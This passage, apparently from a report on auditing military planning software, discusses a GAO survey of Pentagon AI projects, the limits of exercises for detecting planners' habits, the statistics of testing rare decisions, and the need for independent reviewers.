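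Officials also do not always follow the existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may improve. If nobody monitors a project, new vehicles or rules could make an earlier audit out of date without anyone noticing.

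### Limits of exercises and reviewers

Planners in an exercise know that no one will die and that someone is watching, so they may check their plans more carefully than usual. They may also be less attached to a plan the organisers have just given them than to one they have worked on for hours. Finding a habit in an exercise is therefore stronger evidence than finding none.

To measure this effect, the organisers should include some missions that reproduce the original conditions exactly. Suppose the log shows that a planner always chose C when C was current and the guideline was in force. If the planner picks B in an exercise under the same conditions, the exercise itself has changed the planner's behaviour, and its other results may not apply to real missions. A realistic workload also helps, and the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook calls for measuring how people and machines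 work together under high workload or stress.

Rare decisions are harder to test. If a dilemma arises once in 200 missions, a log of 1,000 missions will contain about five examples, too few to split by workload, planner and current plan. Exercises can supply more, but a solver that chooses correctly in 30 out of 30 cases could still have an error rate of almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is wrong less than 1% of the time would take 299 correct choices in a row. According to the same guidebook, data that represents normal conditions is not enough for rare but important events and may be counterproductive. The exercise organisers therefore have to invent such cases, and they may not think of the ones that matter most.

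Reviewers may also share the planners' habits, so some of them should come from outside the planning cell. The interview at Dow carried the same risk. No reviewer should know which plan was current or which one the solver suggested. The organisers need outside help as well, because they can only vary the conditions they think of. For example, if nobody in the cell has noticed that the software always lists the safest plan first, they won't think to change the order.
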